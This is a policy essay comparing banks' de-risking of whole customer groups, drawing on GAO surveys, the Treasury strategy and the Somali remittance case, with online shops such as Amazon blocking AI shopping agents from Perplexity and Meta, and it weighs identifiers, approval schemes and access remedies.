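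Small deployers could share the fixed costs of monitoring by buying it from a specialist or from the company that supplies their model. The model supplier could provide it cheaply, since it may already screen the same traffic for its own purposes. But this would give a few large companies information about their smaller competitors' customers, and add to the concentration of power that Chan and colleagues fear. A contract that forbids the supplier to use the data for anything else would help, if someone checked that the supplier complied.

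Open-source developers who publish an agent's code for free usually do not run it for others, cannot see what it does, and earn nothing per session to pay for an audit. They could not meet a duty to monitor every copy, and imposing one might stop them from publishing. The duty should fall on whoever runs the agent as a service, since that firm has the records and the income. The developer could still build logging and identifiers into the code, which would lower the fixed cost of compliance for every small firm that uses it.

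## Refusing whole groups of customers, and refusing agents

A bank can avoid the cost of checks and the risk of a penalty by not serving a customer. "De-risking" means refusing or dropping whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk each one poses. Online shops have begun to refuse AI agents too, partly for security and partly to protect their sales and advertising.

### Why a bank closes a profitable account

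Suppose a small firm sends migrants' wages to their families abroad. It brings its bank $20,000 a year, and the bank spends $15,000 a year on checking it. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that criminals use the firm, the bank misses it, and regulators impose a $50 million penalty. The bank gains from keeping the account only if

*R* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *R* is the revenue, *C* the cost of checks, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* its size. The expected penalty is 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000. Keeping the account therefore costs the bank $45,000 a year on average, and closing it is the rational choice, even though nothing would go wrong in 999 years out of 1,000.

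| What changes | Revenue | Checks | Expected penalty | Average result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 | −$45,000 |
| Regulators accept half the checks, and the risk stays the same | $20,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 | −$37,500 |
| The bank spends $10,000 more on checks and halves the risk | $20,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | −$30,000 |
| The penalty is $5 million | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
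| The chance of a penalty is 1 in 20,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 | +$2,500 |

Cheaper or better checks would not make this account worth keeping. The bank could raise its fees, but the firm would have to pay more than three times what it pays now.

A bank rarely knows how risky a particular firm is, so it judges the firm by its impression of the whole trade. A careful firm whose true risk is 1 in 20,000 has no cheap way to prove it, and loses its account along with the careless ones. The bank also ignores the cost to the firm's customers. If closing the account saved the bank $45,000 but made 1,500 families each pay $40 more a year to send money another way, the families would lose $60,000 a year in total.

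### What banks near the Mexican border reported

In 2018 GAO published a study of banks in 33 counties along the border with Mexico. Large amounts of cash change hands there, and branches filed two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as branches in other high-risk counties. GAO surveyed 406 banks nationwide, including all 115 that operated in the border region, and interviewed 19 of those 115.

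About 80 per cent of the border banks closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money laundering risk. Most gave reasons specific to the customer. Of the banks that closed accounts, 93 per cent cited suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the account and 80 per cent cited customers who did not answer questions adequately. GAO does not count a closure as de-risking if the bank has credible evidence of suspicious activity.

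Banks gave different reasons for turning away whole types of business. About three quarters of border banks limited or refused accounts for money services businesses, and nearly as many did so for foreign companies engaged in cross-border trade. The most common reason, cited by 88 per cent, was that these customers were riskier than the bank would accept. But 80 per cent also cited the closer attention these customers drew from regulators, which GAO considers a possible sign of de-risking. One bank told GAO that it no longer served money services businesses because it wanted to look good to its regulator and because they brought high risk and little reward. Another stayed out of a border town because it feared a penalty could shut down the whole bank.

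Three of the 19 banks automatically closed an account after a set number of suspicious activity reports (SARs), ranging from one to four. Some bankers said they had filed reports on activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. An innocent customer can therefore lose an account because of a report the bank filed only to protect itself.

The survey is limited because fewer than half the banks responded, and banks have a reason to blame regulators for unpopular decisions. It also shows how many banks closed accounts, which is weak evidence of how many customers lost one. Among the few banks that supplied numbers for 2016, two very large banks made most of the closures, which amounted to less than half a per cent of those two banks' accounts.

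Branch closures are harder to attribute to the rules. Border counties had been losing branches since 2012, but so had the rest of the country. In GAO's statistical model, counties with a higher money-laundering risk were more likely to lose branches, but so were urban counties and those with younger or richer residents. The losses in younger and richer counties fit a general shift to online banking.

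### Low profit or regulation?

The 2020 Act required the Treasury to study the problem. The resulting strategy identifies profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023). The Treasury considers the most affected customers to be small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones.

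Lawyers criticized the strategy in two commentaries. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argues that it plays down the government's part in driving banks away from risky customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) makes a similar criticism in its title.

"Profitability" does not settle the question, because the cost of checks and the expected penalty both reduce profit. Without the risk of a penalty, the money-transfer firm above would earn its bank $5,000 a year, so the bank closes the account because of regulation. If the firm brought in $1,000 and cost $1,500 to serve even without checks, the bank would close its account under any rules. In 2015, a Treasury official quoted by GAO said that banks often closed accounts more because the risk had become too expensive to take than because they could not manage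 it. That supports the first explanation, though the official was relying on what banks told the Treasury.

### Remittances, charities and exports

In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of Somali-American transfer firms after its regulator had criticised its controls. Other banks were unwilling to take the firms. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* argues that such cases are more serious than the ordinary de-risking that Treasury's strategy concentrates on. Each bank may have a defensible reason to refuse, but when nearly all banks refuse the same firms, those firms are left without a bank.

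Customers that banks refuse may turn to channels that the authorities can hardly see. In a GAO study of remittances to fragile countries, nine of the 12 money transfer firms interviewed had begun moving money outside the banks, for example by cash courier. A bank that drops such a firm reduces its own risk, but the money keeps moving and no bank monitors it.

Charities more often face delayed transfers than closed accounts. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit organisations, published a survey of 305 American charities that worked abroad. Two thirds had problems with banks: 37 per cent had transfers delayed, and about 6 per cent had lost an account. Forty-two per cent said they carried cash when transfers failed to arrive on time. In remarks on its strategy, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) acknowledged that de-risking can hold up humanitarian aid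 and disaster relief.

The best evidence on the wider economy concerns correspondent banks, which handle payments abroad for banks that have no branches there. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz used confidential information on correspondents that had dropped local banks in emerging Europe as enforcement of financial crime rules tightened. They found that the local banks' business customers then exported less, and some stopped exporting. These companies replaced only part of the lost sales at home, so their revenue and employment fell.

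This is stronger evidence than a survey because it measures what happened to companies that had no say in the correspondent's decision. It does not establish that the correspondents were wrong to leave, since some of the local banks may have had poor controls, but the decision hurt honest exporters either way.

### Is de-risking overstated?

There is a reasonable case that de-risking, where banks refuse whole groups of customers, is overstated. The large banks in GAO's survey closed few of their accounts, most closures had a specific reason, and most charities kept their accounts. The Bank for International Settlements counted about 20 per cent fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011, but the value of cross-border payments grew over that period. The term is also loose enough to cover a bank that simply wants more profitable customers.

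But closures are spread unevenly, which an average does not show. If a bank with a million accounts closes 4,000, it has closed only 0.4 per cent of them, but those could include every money-transfer firm in a city. De-risking does not seem to threaten access to banking in general, but it was serious for Somali families in 2015, and it is serious for an exporter whose bank has lost its only correspondent bank.

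### Remedies, and what they achieved

Lighter checks for low-risk customers reduce *C* in the formula. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had allowed them for years, but found in a 2021 review that countries and firms used them too little. In February 2025 it changed its standards so that checks must be "proportionate" to the risk and countries should encourage lighter ones where the risk is low. In June it issued new guidance on financial inclusion. These changes should help people with small, simple accounts, but they would do little for the firm in the table, which stays unprofitable even if its checks cost half as much.

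A 2014 US law let federal authorities rely on state inspections of money-transfer firms to avoid duplicating work. Six months later, Merchants Bank closed the Somali accounts.

Notice gives a customer time to find another bank. The Treasury's strategy encouraged longer notice periods where possible, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). Britain goes further by generally requiring banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they end a contract signed since late April 2026, except in cases of suspected crime. In the United States, the September 2026 statement on the secrecy of SARs lets banks explain more but does not require them to. An explanation helps most when the bank has made a mistake that the customer can correct, and least when the bank objects to the customer's whole line of business.

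President Trump's executive order of August 2025 dealt mainly with another complaint, that banks had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. It required regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, and two of them proposed a rule to that effect in October. GAO's survey suggests that such concerns influenced banks, since about 68 per cent of the border banks that closed accounts cited the reputational risk of the customer type. But banks may still worry about their reputations without examiners encouraging them to, and the order did not change the expected penalty for laundering.

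The 2026 proposals on compliance programmes would make regulators less likely to punish a bank for one missed crime. In the table, this is the kind of change that leads the bank to keep the account. The executive order on immigration and financial risk has the opposite effect for some of the same customers, because it gives banks a new reason to regard immigrants as risky.

The European Union has instead given its legal residents a right to a basic payment account since 2016, unless opening one would break the anti-money-laundering rules. The right covers consumers, including migrants who send money, but not the businesses that transfer it for them.

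It is hard to say how much any of this achieved. The Treasury's strategy recommended tracking changes in banking relationships with money services businesses, charities and foreign banks, according to ABA Banking Journal. GAO had found in 2018 that regulators reviewed their rules without examining whether the rules led banks to drop customers.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Shops have started to restrict agents in their terms. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred agents that buy on a user's behalf, unless eBay gives permission. Shopify, whose software runs many small shops' websites, added a notice in 2025 against agents that complete a payment without a final review step.

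The most important dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts, disguising the agent's activity as human browsing and putting customer data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon was using its dominance to stifle competition.

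A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, paused the order about a week later (*Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, Bloomberg Law, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool.

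The court ruled narrowly, expressly leaving open questions about other laws and other facts, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might pursue them if they are the ones who access its site. The judges had worried that Amazon's theory could make users criminally liable for using an agent.

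The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By then the case was back in the district court, and no injunction kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon's site.

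A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

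The Perplexity ruling may not help Meta much. Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud, and those computers would contact Amazon, so a court could decide that Meta itself accesses the site.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. One way to separate these concerns from commercial motives is to ask whether a well-designed agent could resolve each one.

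| Objection to Muse | Who makes it | Could a better agent satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not identify itself while browsing | Amazon | Yes, with an agent identifier |
| It appears to capture and store customers' login details | Amazon | Yes, with a credential that grants limited permission without a password |
| It scrapes data from customers' accounts | Amazon | Mostly, by limiting what the agent may read |
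| It bypasses Amazon's personalised product pages | Amazon | Only by shopping the way Amazon prefers |
| It threatens Amazon's income from advertising | Press commentary | No, unless agents pay attention to advertisements or Meta pays Amazon |

The first three are real concerns. Meta answers the second by saying that Muse keeps login details in secure storage, where the AI can use them but not see them. Both companies may be right, since Amazon objects to the storage and Meta's assurance is about what the AI can see. Hiding the details from the AI would not protect them from a thief who broke into the storage.

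The last two are commercial. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in a year, around 10 per cent of its total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks who will own the relationship with the customer when an agent does the buying, and how money will change hands. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. On that view, Amazon could refuse even an agent that met every security requirement.

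A bank drops a customer on whom it expects to lose money, but a shop may refuse an agent whose orders are profitable because it hopes the customer will return in person. Suppose an order earns a shop $3, and a human visit earns another $4 from advertising. An agent's order earns $2.80 after 20 cents of expected fraud, while an order made in person earns $7. Blocking the agent then pays if more than 40 per cent of the blocked customers return to buy in person ($2.80 ÷ $7). If perfect identifiers removed the fraud, the figure would rise only to 43 per cent. Amazon can hope for that many customers to return, but a small shop that blocks agents may lose the sale.

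Identifiers can leave an honest agent worse off. A shop can use one line of code to block an agent that identifies itself, while an agent that imitates a person may get through. If shops use identifiers mainly to refuse agents, developers will have a reason to leave them out, much as money transfer firms without bank accounts turned to couriers.

### Who loses if only approved agents get in

Chan and colleagues suggest that services might reject an agent whose identifier lacks certain guarantees, such as evidence of its security. If this became a general rule, the harm would probably be as uneven as in banking. No study has measured this harm, so what follows is inference.

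Small developers would struggle to pay for approval. If 200 shops each ran their own review, at a cost to the developer of $2,000 each, a new company would have to spend $400,000 before its agent could shop as widely as a large rival's. One shared approval would reduce the cost, but one rejection would then shut an agent out of every shop that relied on it. If ten shops each had an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting an agent, it would almost never be shut out of all ten. If they all used the same list, it would have a 10 per cent chance of being shut out of them all. The Somali firms had this problem, because the banks had all reached the same conclusion.

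People who run their own agents have no deployer to vouch for them. Some run their own agents to commit fraud, but others want to keep medical or financial information on their own computers, or use a model adapted to their own language. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, were among those who supported Perplexity in court, according to the cover of a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026).

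Approved deployers may also insist on a passport or driving licence. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers that a deployer's software does not recognise, or a name that differs between two documents. These people might be able to buy from a shop themselves but be unable to get an agent that the shop accepts.

Disabled people could lose the most if shops refuse agents. A blind shopper might ask an agent to compare photographs that a shop has not described in text, and someone who cannot use a mouse might rely on an agent to fill in forms. Requiring these customers to complete a purchase themselves may prevent them from buying.

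Filters can also mistakenly block customers who use software to click or type for them. Suppose 2 per cent of a shop's customers use such software, and the filter wrongly blocks 20 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million customers, it would wrongly block 4,000 who use the software and 4,900 who don't. The shop might be satisfied with an overall error rate of 0.89 per cent, although 2 per cent of its customers suffered 45 per cent of the errors.

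### Which financial remedies would transfer

Lighter checks for low-risk activity would the transfer well to agents. A shop does not need to know who is behind an agent that compares kettle prices, and a valid payment may be enough for a small purchase. The shop could require an approved deployer and a verified identity only for goods such as laboratory supplies. This would keep most shopping open to small developers and self-run agents. A shop worried about security has little reason to object, since a stolen card is just as dangerous when a person uses it.

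Notice periods work badly for agents, because a filter blocks requests in milliseconds and a user who wants a train ticket for this evening cannot wait 90 days. Giving a reason for the refusal is more useful. The shop could return a short code showing whether the agent lacks an identifier, has exceeded a limit or belongs to a banned category. The agent could fix either of the first two problems immediately or hand over to its user. Codes should not reveal exactly what triggered the filter, or attackers would use them to practise evading it.

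Chan and colleagues would let a user ask for human review when a deployer has stopped an agent, and services could offer the same when they refuse one. A shop would not want to pay someone to review a refused $10 order, but it could review a sample of complaints. It could also let disabled customers register an assistant once, so that the filter stops blocking it.

A rule could similarly lower a shop's expected loss from accepting agents by making the credential's issuer bear fraud losses, provided the agent's credential was valid and the purchase was within the spending limit. Card networks already have a similar arrangement, in which a bank that confirms an online payment with the cardholder usually bears the fraud loss instead of the shop. But an issuer that carries this risk would face the same calculation as a bank deciding whether to keep a customer's account, and may refuse credentials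 to small developers or unusual users. Capping the issuer's liability would limit such refusals, just as a smaller penalty led the bank to keep the account in the table.

None of these remedies would make Amazon accept an agent that it refuses for commercial reasons. A right of access, like the European right to a basic account, could require this, but it would be excessive for ordinary shops. A bakery, for example, should be free to take orders only from people. The case for a right of access is stronger for services that people cannot easily replace, such as tax offices, electricity companies and banks, and for disabled users who depend on an agent. Where a dominant shop blocks rivals' agents while offering its own, competition authorities are better placed to act than a regulator of agent identifiers, because they can examine whether the security reasons alone would justify the block.

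Regulators could also avoid the lack of data that hampers the debate about banks if large services published how many agents they refuse, why, and how often they reverse a refusal after a complaint. Services should break the figures down by type of deployer, with a category for agents that have no deployer, because a total would hide refusals concentrated in particular groups, as the 0.4 per cent figure for closed bank accounts does. Counting disabled users is harder, since most would rightly not want to tell every shop about a disability. Researchers could instead send test orders through common accessibility tools and compare how often shops refuse them, much as Findley and colleagues tested company providers.
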